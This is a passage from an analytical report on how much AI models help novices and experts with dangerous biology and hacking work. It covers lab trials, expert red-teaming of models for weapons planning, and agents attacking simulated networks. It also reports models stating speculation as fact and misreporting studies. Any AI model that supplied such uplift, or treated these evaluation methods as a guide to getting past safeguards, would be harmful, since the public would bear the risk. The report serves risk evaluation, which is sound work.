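The novices also failed to spot wrong answers. In the cloning task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 before assembling them. By the trial's original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials chose the right ones, but only 12 ended up with the right products. It looked as though most had known what to do but lacked the manual skill.

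Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, did the analysis jointly. Many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 used a wrong combination and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, compared with a success rate of 21% on the original count.

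This changes the explanation of the trial's result. Choosing the pieces means comparing sequences on a computer, so manual practice would not have helped. The models often gave incorrect advice, and the novices did not know enough to reject it. The 41% may overstate how well the group as a whole would do, because the people who arrived at a workable plan were probably the more capable ones. Even so, many failures originally attributed to poor manual skill began with mistakes made at the computer.

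Hands-on skill still mattered. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI group rated it above any single model. Watching someone keep a sample sterile may teach more than reading a description. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group lost confidence in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. At Los Alamos, an early version of the pilot used a model that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve that problem, but participants then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

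Tacit knowledge alone doesn't explain these results, though, because AI would then have helped least with the most hands-on work. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it anyway, and it was the task where AI helped most clearly. AI showed no benefit in cloning, which includes a large step that people can do entirely on a computer.

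### Whether the need for a competent user will last

One reading of these trials is that users' lack of skill limits what they can do with AI help. Models had already outscored virologists on troubleshooting questions, yet novices with months of paid time and a fully equipped laboratory still mostly failed. If this reading is right, better answers will still be of little use to people who can't ask for them, judge them or carry them out, and rising scores on biology tests will overstate the danger from amateurs.

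The opposing view is that the trial's result reflects the weakness of the models it tested. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 avoid several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written prompts much better. The second improvement is direct evidence that models need less guidance, since they give better answers to equally poor questions. It also came after the forecasters had predicted only slow progress for future novices. But these findings concern the quality of advice. No one appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models, so it is unknown how much the improvement would raise novices' success.

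The two sides also disagree about how long the manual skills take to learn. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic handling in days with supervision and in weeks without it. By their estimates, learning to follow a whole protocol and recognize common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and they cite the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, a biological engineering competition, each year as evidence that these skills are attainable.

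Those students learned the skills, but usually with teachers, teammates and a working laboratory, so their success doesn't show that someone could learn them alone. Active Site's internet group is a better test of that. After up to 156 hours, 78% could measure liquids accurately and 55% could keep cells alive, which fits Jia and colleagues' estimate for basic handling. Fewer than one in five could complete the cloning or produce the virus. A determined person could continue beyond eight weeks, and the AI group's faster progress through the early steps might then lead to more completed work.

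The ability to recognize a good plan may be harder to replace. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can design cloning experiments and write usable instructions for them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, produced acceptable instructions 27% of the time. Given ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, it solved 36 (72%) at least once. A user who could pick out a correct attempt would therefore get a working plan far more often than one who had to use the first. Failed plans usually look complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knows what the experiment requires can see their mistakes.

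This gap between 27% and 72% is a rough measure of what a competent user still adds to a very capable model. A novice can close some of it by trying plans until one works. Participants in Active Site's trial, for example, could send their DNA for sequencing and learn within a day whether it was right. But each failure uses up time and materials, and a sequencing result shows that something went wrong but not why. Developers are also working on AI's ability to diagnose failures. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that test whether agents can interpret ambiguous raw data from routine laboratory experiments.

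Automation can replace some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote programs for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA, and all three real experiments succeeded. The programs often had errors at first, but the model fixed them when given the error message. It did worse in simulation, apparently because it did not always check its work there, whereas in the laboratory people kept running the program until no errors remained. A novice could give this kind of guidance, since it takes persistence but no knowledge of biology.

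Robots have not yet removed the need for trained people. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for the robots and instruments, while the researchers designed the experiments and operated the bench. A novice would also need access to such equipment. Automation may therefore help trained people first, even if it eventually makes training less important.

The need for a competent user currently seems to be a real barrier in laboratory work, but the trials do not show that it is fixed. The part of the barrier that comes from wrong advice should shrink as models improve, because novices will have fewer mistakes to catch. In that case, the model needs less human guidance because it has gained skill. The part that comes from the difficulty of manual work will probably shrink more slowly, because it depends on practice or machinery.

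Trials of this design cannot measure the model's ability separately from the participants' ability to use it. METR notes in its account of the trial's lessons that this one measured the two together. A null result could come from a weak model or a weak user, and a positive result in a later trial could come from improvement in either. The setting could also make the results misleading in either direction. Active Site made the work easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials, dividing the work into separate tasks and choosing a virus that is easier to make than influenza. But participants could not study at home, stopped after eight weeks and had chatbots instead of agents or specialized biology tools, which could have made the work harder.

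A better design would give similar groups of novices different models, or give one group a model as a chatbot and another the same model as an agent that leads the work. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million and says most costs are fixed, so adding another model would be fairly cheap once the participants are in place. Time is the harder constraint, because setting up the trial took four people more than a year and companies released four new leading models while it was running. METR proposes running a new trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests companies run before each release still predict what people can do in a laboratory.

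## Trials and red-teaming with trained scientists

Many novices got little from AI in the laboratory because they could not tell good advice from bad. Trained scientists often can, so tests with them come closer to measuring how much AI adds to what skilled people can do. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which reports its results in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models to describe its tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and credits only Anthropic with a trial of how much its model helps people, in groups of eight to ten.

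### Biologists with doctorates

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes two trials with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons or biodefense. In the first, participants had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric and checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. Six participants had only the internet, while others also had Opus 4.6 or a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on the task five times as an agent.

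| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Participants with Mythos Preview earned about 64% of the available points on average, and those with only the internet earned about 37%, a significant difference. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and all but two participants had at least four critical failures in theirs. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would count as notable. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which is difficult for experts too.

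The group with Opus 4.5 had fewer critical failures than the group with the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group also had four days instead of three, with the same 16-hour limit. A gap of about one failure between groups may therefore come from the participants or the conditions rather than the model.

The agent did about as well as the biologists who used the same model. All five of its runs scored at or above the biologists' median, so a typical biologist with a PhD added little or nothing to what the model wrote alone. The best biologists did add something, since about a sixth of all the biologists outscored the agent's best run. The best biologist's protocol had two critical failures, while every agent run had at least three.

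In the second trial, ten biologists had 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe with Mythos Preview. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they found technical gaps in even the best ones. Because all ten biologists had the model, the trial did not measure how much it helped them compared with the internet alone. Specialists in virology and biodefense, working on the same kind of scenario with the same model, consistently reached largely feasible plans. The two groups' results differed because of specialized knowledge, and the model did not make up for the ten biologists' lack of it.

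### Saving time and supplying judgment

More than a dozen specialists red-teamed the model, deliberately trying to get dangerous help from it, and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant it offered nothing beyond a simple web search, and a 2 meant it saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighboring fields. A 3 meant it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it offered the kind of rare insight that only a world-leading expert could provide. The median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

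On this scale, a 2 means experts can do their existing work faster, and a 4 means they can do something they could not do before. The specialists found that Mythos Preview could compress weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session. However, it rarely offered ideas beyond the published literature, and its judgment was poor. It often proposed complicated designs when simpler ones would work better, and it stated speculation as confidently as established fact. When a user started from a flawed assumption, it tended to build on the assumption instead of challenging it. Anthropic concluded that the model was a "powerful force-multiplier of existing capabilities."

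In the risk models described earlier, saving time mostly raises the number of attempts and their chance of success. It increases the damage per attack only if the AI supplies something the experts lacked. A median of 2 is therefore evidence that AI makes capable people more productive, but only weak evidence that it raises the maximum damage they could cause.

The evidence is stronger for one narrow kind of work. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, had tested 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. They received measurements of some unfamiliar RNA sequences, predicted how other sequences would perform and designed better ones. With minimal prompting, Mythos Preview scored, on average, above the 75th percentile of these people on design and above the 90th on prediction. A model can use the data in this task to check its own predictions, but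 a plan for a long research project has no such check, so someone has to recognize a bad idea before trying it.

### Results from later models

Anthropic became less certain of its conclusions as its models improved. It called its judgment on Mythos 5, released in June 2026, "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

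Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, again gives a median rating of 2 from biology experts. Those who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 the same as Mythos 5 or lower. Of the three chemistry experts, two thought the new model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. No expert gave it a 4. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the scarce specialists a team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records a change to the threshold for novel weapons, so this conclusion answers a slightly different question from the one Anthropic had asked about Mythos Preview. The experts' ratings are easier to compare because the scale stayed the same.

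For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also compared scientists with different amounts of relevant knowledge. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, although specialists still noticed technical problems the model missed.

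This is some of the best evidence that AI can replace specialized knowledge, but it comes from only five teams. Nobody did the task without AI, so it is unclear how far apart the two groups would have been without it. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The generalists also had doctorates and a partner who knew how to get the most from the model.

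In a different assignment, Anthropic asked some of its own science fellows, who had less expertise, to plan an attack using instructions similar to the experts'. Graders found the fellows' plans only marginally feasible, while the plans that experts made with the model were largely feasible. The fellows said they needed their own knowledge of the subject to ask questions that produced useful answers. Across the exercises, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while other users carried the errors forward. Some of the model's calculations were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some precise-looking figures were guesses.

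Anthropic listed four weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgment. It sometimes misreported what published studies had found, though it almost never invented a citation. It gave estimates without the right degree of caution and made plans that ignored limits on staff or laboratory space. Better prompts and scaffolding reduced these problems somewhat, but the lack of ideas and gaps in knowledge persisted. Most of the weaknesses are in work that falls to the person guiding the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports no improvement on several of them.

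*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card for the next Mythos model, quotes results from a similar exercise in November. It had two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements, with 16 participants in each. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team of specialists wrote the highest-rated one. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

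The estimated time savings nearly doubled between these two models, but the resulting plans remained low in feasibility. The graders estimated how long it would take to reproduce a report, regardless of its value. A report that would take fifteen days to reproduce is of limited use to an attacker if its plan is infeasible. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably does not cross the threshold, but doubts that people could use these methods to tell in advance when a model will. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses.

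### A challenge to the evidence

Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. They objected that the decision depended too heavily on slow, subjective evaluations by possibly fewer than ten experts. They were also highly concerned that Anthropic had not asked outsiders to assess the model's biological and chemical abilities or check Anthropic's conclusions, although it had done so for other risks. They wanted more experts, an independent assessment with access to the unpublished data, and new automated tests. By their count, Anthropic had added none for this threshold since May.

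They also questioned whether the sequence-design test had brought out the model's full ability. They estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, measured in money. If a larger computing budget improves the model's results, the published scores understate its skill.

The chemistry ratings show why the number of experts matters. The scores were 3, 3 and 0, so replacing one expert could change the median from "comparable to a specialist" to "no better than a web search." Adding automated tests would help less than adding experts, because models already do well on many of those tests. Mythos 5.1, for example, scored 0.58 on a virology test where experts averaged 0.22. The weaknesses that kept it below the threshold appeared when people tried to use it for long, open-ended work. In the system card, Anthropic similarly calls automated tests necessary but insufficient.

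Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the reviewers directly. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as external evaluators of that model. But Frontier Design had already helped test Mythos 5.1, and running an exercise for a company is different from independently judging the risk. The reviewers pointed to a better precedent, SecureBio's assessment of one of Anthropic's risk reports with access to non-public information.

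### Why trials with experts are difficult

Experts are expensive and scarce, so the groups in these trials are small. A comparison between 12 people with AI and six without can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, at which the average person with AI outscores about 93% of those without it. AI could give experts a large and dangerous advantage that a trial this small would probably miss.

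Trained scientists also start from very different skill levels. A virologist who has done a procedure many times may succeed without AI, while a biologist from another field may gain a lot from it. In groups of six or ten, one or two such people can change the result. Beginners can also succeed without help when the tasks are easy. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a laboratory pilot with eight people in which AI made no visible difference, partly because everyone did surprisingly well at the basic procedures.

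Results also depend on what the model is compared with. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic aimed to measure help relative to the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. That is a sensible way to track AI's overall progress, but it doesn't show how much the newest model adds for a scientist who already uses last year's.

A crossover design would reduce the first two problems. Each scientist would do one task with AI and another of similar difficulty without it. Researchers would randomly assign which task came first and which one came with AI. Comparing each person's two results would largely cancel out differences in training. If the correlation between a person's two scores, apart from the effect of AI, is *r*, a crossover trial needs (1 − *r*)/2 times as many people as a trial with two separate groups. With a correlation of 0.6, 12 scientists in a crossover trial would give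 as precise an answer as 60 split into two groups.

The design takes twice as much of each scientist's time, and people may learn something from the AI in the first task that helps them in the second, which would make AI look less useful than it is. Finding two equally difficult tasks is also hard when each takes weeks in a laboratory. Short tasks, such as diagnosing a failed experiment, would suit the design better. Part of the computer-based study of novices already worked this way.

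A literature review from mid-2026 found 11 trials of AI help in biology, none of which tested experts in a laboratory. No such trial appears to have been published since, so we do not know whether the better protocols that PhD-level biologists wrote with Mythos Preview would lead to more successful experiments. Experts have the manual skills that many novices lacked, so they might turn better advice into results more easily. But they might also have found and fixed most of the mistakes without AI help.

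### Whether experts or novices gain more

The most direct comparison is from 2024, when OpenAI gave planning tasks to 50 biology experts and 50 students, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. The gains were larger for experts, but these results were not statistically significant, and GPT-4 was far weaker than today's models.

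With newer models, novices gained more from AI in relative terms and experts gained more in absolute terms. On computer-based biology problems, novices' accuracy more than tripled with AI, a rise of 12 percentage points. In the Mythos Preview trial, the biologists' average score was 1.7 times as high with AI, an increase of 27 points. Neither comparison is fair, because the two studies used different tasks, models and scoring. Laboratory trials cannot settle which group gains more either, because only novices have taken part in them.

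Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helps most where the user knows least. But one of them warned that this may partly be an illusion, because people have trouble recognizing errors outside their own field.

The studies differ too much to show whether experts or novices gain more. They suggest that trained scientists working just outside their specialty gain a great deal, at least in planning. These scientists know enough to question the model's advice, and the model can supply much of what they are missing. Anthropic's crop disease exercise and the finding that Mythos Preview filled gaps in neighboring fields both fit this pattern. Such people could matter in practice, because the scientists who led Aum Shinrikyo's and al-Qaeda's biological programs were also working outside their specialties. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists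 using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company has already blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development.

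## The same tasks with more and with less human help

Laboratory work needs someone at the bench, so biology trials cannot easily compare a scientist who has AI help with a model that has no human help. In hacking, an AI agent can attempt the whole job, so researchers can keep the task the same and change how much a person contributes. RAND did this in its two cybersecurity studies, but it also changed the model.

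### What changed between RAND's two studies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned the first study to learn how much AI helps non-expert attackers. RAND asked the 157 participants to carry out three simulated attacks from start to finish. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, so the difference is only weak evidence that novices gained more.

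The chatbots seem to have helped novices mainly to get started. The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each attack, perhaps because AI taught them the basics and encouraged them to continue. Safeguards also hindered some participants. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages.

In the second study, Claude Code solved the same challenges using the 4.6 versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do what technically trained people had failed to do with chatbots.

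The model, the scaffolding and the person's part in the work all changed between the two studies, and other differences may also have contributed to the results. A model that refuses less often looks more capable even if its skill is the same. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had left on a target. The first study measured how often people succeeded, while the second showed that an agent could solve each challenge but did not establish how reliably.

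### An experiment that could separate the causes

The two studies fill opposite corners of a table, leaving the other two empty.

| | Person using a chatbot | Agent with almost no human input |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models of August 2025 | Almost nobody finished the harder challenges | Not tested |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Not tested | Solved every challenge |

Suppose the 2025 models, running in Claude Code, had solved most of the challenges. The participants' difficulties would then have come mainly from working through a chatbot, and the models would already have been skilled enough. If people using the 2026 models as chatbots solved most of them, better answers alone would explain the change. If neither group did well, success would depend on having both a better model and an agent to run it. We can measure that dependence by comparing two differences:

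*interaction = (new agent − old agent) − (new chatbot − old chatbot)*

Each term is a success rate. An interaction of zero means a better model raises the success rate by the same amount in either format, so we can credit the model and the format separately. A large positive interaction means much of the improvement appears only when both the model and the format change, and we cannot divide that part fairly between skill and independence.

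Moving from a chatbot to an agent also changes both the scaffolding and the person's part in the work. A third column, in which novices direct an agent, would separate the two effects. Comparing these novices with those who use a chatbot would show the effect of the scaffolding, and comparing them with an agent working alone would show whether they help or hinder the agent.

The cheapest empty cell to fill is the one for older models in Claude Code, because it needs no participants, but it can be filled only if the companies still offer those models. The chatbot cells cost more because they do need participants. A trial needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40%. That is roughly as many people as used AI in RAND's whole study, and separate answers for novices and technical users would take twice as many. The trial should also recruit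 everyone at the same time and assign them randomly, because people hired in 2026 may have more practice with AI than those hired in 2025.

### The same models as chatbots and as agents

A student hacking competition came close to this design. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes the 24-hour event, for which the organizers wrote 17 new challenges. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and received a chat assistant that offered three Claude models. The researchers also ran those models as agents, each with four kinds of scaffolding.

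The best agent would have come second among the human teams. It used Sonnet 4.5, ran for about four hours in total and cost about $95. Claude Code with the same model would have come third. The study's participants also had Sonnet 4.5, so access to a better model does not explain why they fell behind. The comparison is imperfect, though, because fewer than half of the competitors were in the study and the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge.

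The participants' conversations suggest why the agents did so well. The typical user returned a command's output 23 seconds after the assistant proposed it, and users rejected fewer than 1% of its commands. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought these users were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer. Scaffolding can do that part of a user's work with little loss.

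Some users did contribute more. Those with more experience with AI succeeded at 62% of the tasks they brought to it, compared with 27% for those with less. The highest scorers also knew a lot about security and gave the model hypotheses and observations it would not otherwise have had. On hard challenges, people without that knowledge often gave too little context at the start and then, like the agents, kept refining an approach that could not work.

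The agents' results also show how the model and the scaffolding interact. The table gives how many of the 17 challenges each combination solved.

| Scaffolding | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent designed for a student benchmark (NYU) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Agent designed for a professional-level benchmark (Cybench) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| A company's proprietary security agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |

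Replacing the Cybench scaffolding with the proprietary agent added two solved challenges with Haiku 3.5 and nine with Sonnet 4.5. Replacing Haiku with Sonnet likewise added two in the Cybench scaffolding and nine in the proprietary agent. Starting from Haiku in the Cybench scaffolding, making both changes added 11 solved challenges, seven more than the sum of their separate gains.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model limits performance, since no scaffolding made Haiku perform well. But Sonnet with the weakest scaffolding did no better than Haiku with the strongest, so tools also limited a capable model. The exact split between the effects of model and scaffolding depends on only 17 challenges, and Haiku had smaller spending limits. If the cells missing from RAND's data follow a similar pattern, there may be no single answer to how much of the improvement came from skill and how much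 from independence.

### How much scaffolding an attacker needs

Agents with less specialized scaffolding did better in the competition. The two strongest let the model use an ordinary terminal and install whatever tools it needed. The two weaker ones were designed for hacking challenges but restricted the model to custom commands or a fixed set of tools. One of these could not hold an interactive session with a website, so it failed every web challenge with every model.

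METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared commercial coding agents with much simpler scaffolding. One of METR's designs has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. The comparison used time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 appeared to do better than METR's default scaffolding.

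Security firms often place more emphasis on scaffolding, the software around a model. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier*, based on tests of 18 models, says it can "dramatically amplify cyber capabilities." Booz Allen is a government contractor with an interest in this conclusion, but the claim is compatible with METR's result. Models lose much of their ability without a working terminal, but may gain little from anything more elaborate. An attacker who can download a general coding agent therefore doesn't need the expertise to design a specialized one.

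### Hacking challenges with and without hints

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) offers a more direct way to vary guidance while holding the model fixed. It collects 40 challenges from professional-level competitions and divides each into smaller questions. In one challenge, the questions cover which file contains the login details, which file contains the flaw, and so on, ending with the secret text that proves success. In guided mode, the model receives the questions one at a time. In unguided mode, it receives only the overall goal. Scoring only the final answer makes the two modes comparable.

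These hints are better than anything a novice could supply, because the person who wrote them knew the solution. Yet they made little difference to the eight models of 2024, whose average success rate was 9.7% without hints and 10.9% with them, a difference of half a challenge out of 40. Llama 3.1 405B doubled its score from 7.5% to 15%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15%. The step limits also differed, with 15 steps for a whole challenge without hints and five for each question with them.

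Hints helped more when the models had better tools and three attempts. With a full terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 20% of challenges alone and 27.5% with hints. The hardest challenge it solved without hints had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes, while the hardest it solved with hints had taken two hours and three minutes. Guidance therefore let the model solve harder challenges, though it raised the overall success rate only modestly.

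The average gap is small because most of these models could not carry out the steps even after someone had pointed to them, not because they were independent. On the hardest challenge, for example, the hints named the type of attack to use, but no model could execute it. We should expect a small gap both for very weak models, which cannot use the help, and for very strong ones, which don't need it, so a narrowing gap is evidence of independence only if the score with help is already high.

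Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best unguided score on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. *CT0* (2026) reports that, on a subset of 33 challenges with three attempts at each, GPT-5.5 solved 27 in full and a model called alias3 solved 28. Hints could raise GPT-5.5's score by at most 18 percentage points, because it left only six challenges unsolved. Models working alone now score about three times as high as the best model of 2024 did with hints.

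Nobody appears to have published guided scores for recent models under conditions that match their unguided ones, so we cannot trace how the gap between the two has changed. *CT0* reports a guided result of 56.1% for the strongest model in its comparison, but it scores each of 171 small questions separately and allows one attempt at each on a small budget. That result is not comparable to a score for solving whole challenges in three tries, so it does not show that hints now make models worse.

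Tests by security companies show the same trend as the unguided scores. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* describes two rounds run by Forescout. In 2025, 55% of models failed at basic vulnerability research, 93% failed to develop a working attack, and even the best needed considerable human help. In 2026, every model completed both research tasks and half produced a simple attack by themselves. On the hardest of Irregular's private challenges, success rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to about 60% that fall. Both firms sell security services. In both cases, the models became more skilled as well as more independent. Irregular attributes the rise to a mixture of better reasoning, training data and scaffolding.

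### Replacing guidance with a larger budget

An agent working alone can also make up for some missing guidance by working longer. Evaluators measure this effort in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined 71 hacking challenges on which models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, agents solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens.

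Models need more tokens to complete longer tasks. AISI found that no model could complete its simulated corporate attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test with a low token limit can therefore make a model look dependent on people when it has only run out of tokens.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) isolates the effect of money by working out which completed runs would still have succeeded with a lower spending limit. On Cybench, success rises with spending, though unevenly across models. The extra money typically pays for more exploration, more commands and more chances to recover. A skilled supervisor might make these unnecessary by spotting a dead end early. On a test of defensive work, by contrast, the runs that spent the most did not necessarily score highest.

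A novice can buy a larger token budget, unlike expert guidance. The need for a large budget also favors attackers with money, at least until models need fewer tokens. The budget needed has already fallen for shorter tasks. AISI reports that, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest challenges in its set of narrow cyber tasks, some of which would take a person up to 12 hours.

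Working longer helps less when a model cannot tell whether it has succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. In one condition, the model learned whether each answer was correct and could try again. In the other, it learned only that the system had saved its answer. The table shows how many percentage points repeated attempts added to the success rate.

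| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| TerminalBench (tasks in a command line) | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 12.7 | 15.7 |

Feedback made a statistically clear difference only on the expert questions and the software engineering tasks, and the difference was much larger on the questions. One likely reason is that a model can run software to see whether it works but has no similar way to find out that its answer to an expert question is wrong. Hacking is like software engineering in this way, since an agent can usually tell at once whether it has gained access. Biology is often like the expert questions, and part of the problem there was that the novice could not recognize a bad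 plan.

These figures probably understate what a competent checker adds. Even without feedback, a run counted as successful if any of its answers was right, even if the model later abandoned that answer. A person relying on the model would still have to identify the right one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct solution once they found it.

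Newer models gained less from repeated attempts on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, probably because they solved more problems on the first attempt. That would mean they need less correction, though the trend is based on only six models.

### What skilled people still add

Companies that were early users of the strongest hacking models consistently found that the models still worked best when experienced security researchers guided the work and separated real weaknesses from noise. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* describes their experience with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with the models, compared with its usual five to 10 a month, but about 30% of the reported problems were false positives. That share fell as the company adapted the model to its own systems. Cisco wrote that the models'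 claims were wrong often enough to make unreviewed output "worthless."

Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and XBOW all sell security products or services, so they benefit from the view that a model needs skilled people and good tools around it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the free software curl, has less commercial stake in that view. He reported that Mythos found one minor bug in curl, along with several false positives and a problem his team considered insignificant.

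False positives matter more to defenders than to attackers. A company must investigate every report, because ignoring a real one could leave it exposed. An attacker needs only one weakness that works and can often let an agent test the candidates automatically. Even if 30% of reports are false, the attacker still has the 70% that are real. Axios also quotes a Palo Alto Networks executive who expects attackers to learn these tools faster than defenders, since they already understand how attacks work. That is a reason to worry about skilled attackers, but it is weak evidence about novices.

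The student competition included a small test of how much expert help improves an agent's results. The developers of the proprietary agent worked with it on the five challenges it had failed. Together they solved two more, which raised the total from 12 to 14 and would have put the agent in first place. In one case, the agent had spent its whole budget trying to open a program that needed a screen, on a computer without one. A person with relevant experience told it to examine the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to look at more of the program. This help took little effort, but it came from people who knew both the subject and the agent, and the second try also gave the agent more time.

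The best evidence from late 2026 is a study of penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched 40 people in pairs by experience. Nearly all had at least an established record of hands-on testing. One member of each pair had Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other had no AI. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in the same simulated company network. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

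| | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 20 | 20 | 1 run |
| Average valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 (15%) | 13 (65%) | No |

Working alone, the agent found more weaknesses than the average person with AI, but it never got beyond the outer part of the network. It kept returning to one website that led no further. One participant's agent began on the same site, and the participant moved it to another application when progress stalled. Twelve of the 13 successful AI users got in through that application. Judged only by the number of weaknesses found, human help would seem to add nothing, even though it appeared essential to the attack's progress.

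The single run cannot settle whether the agent does worse alone than people do with AI. Seven of the 20 people with AI also failed to reach the internal network. If the agent alone had their 65% chance of success, it would still fail about one run in three. It would take three failures in a row to make chance an unlikely explanation. Yu and colleagues also chose the model partly because it rarely refused to help with security work, and stronger models may need less direction. Mythos Preview, for instance, has completed both of AISI's simulated attacks without human help.

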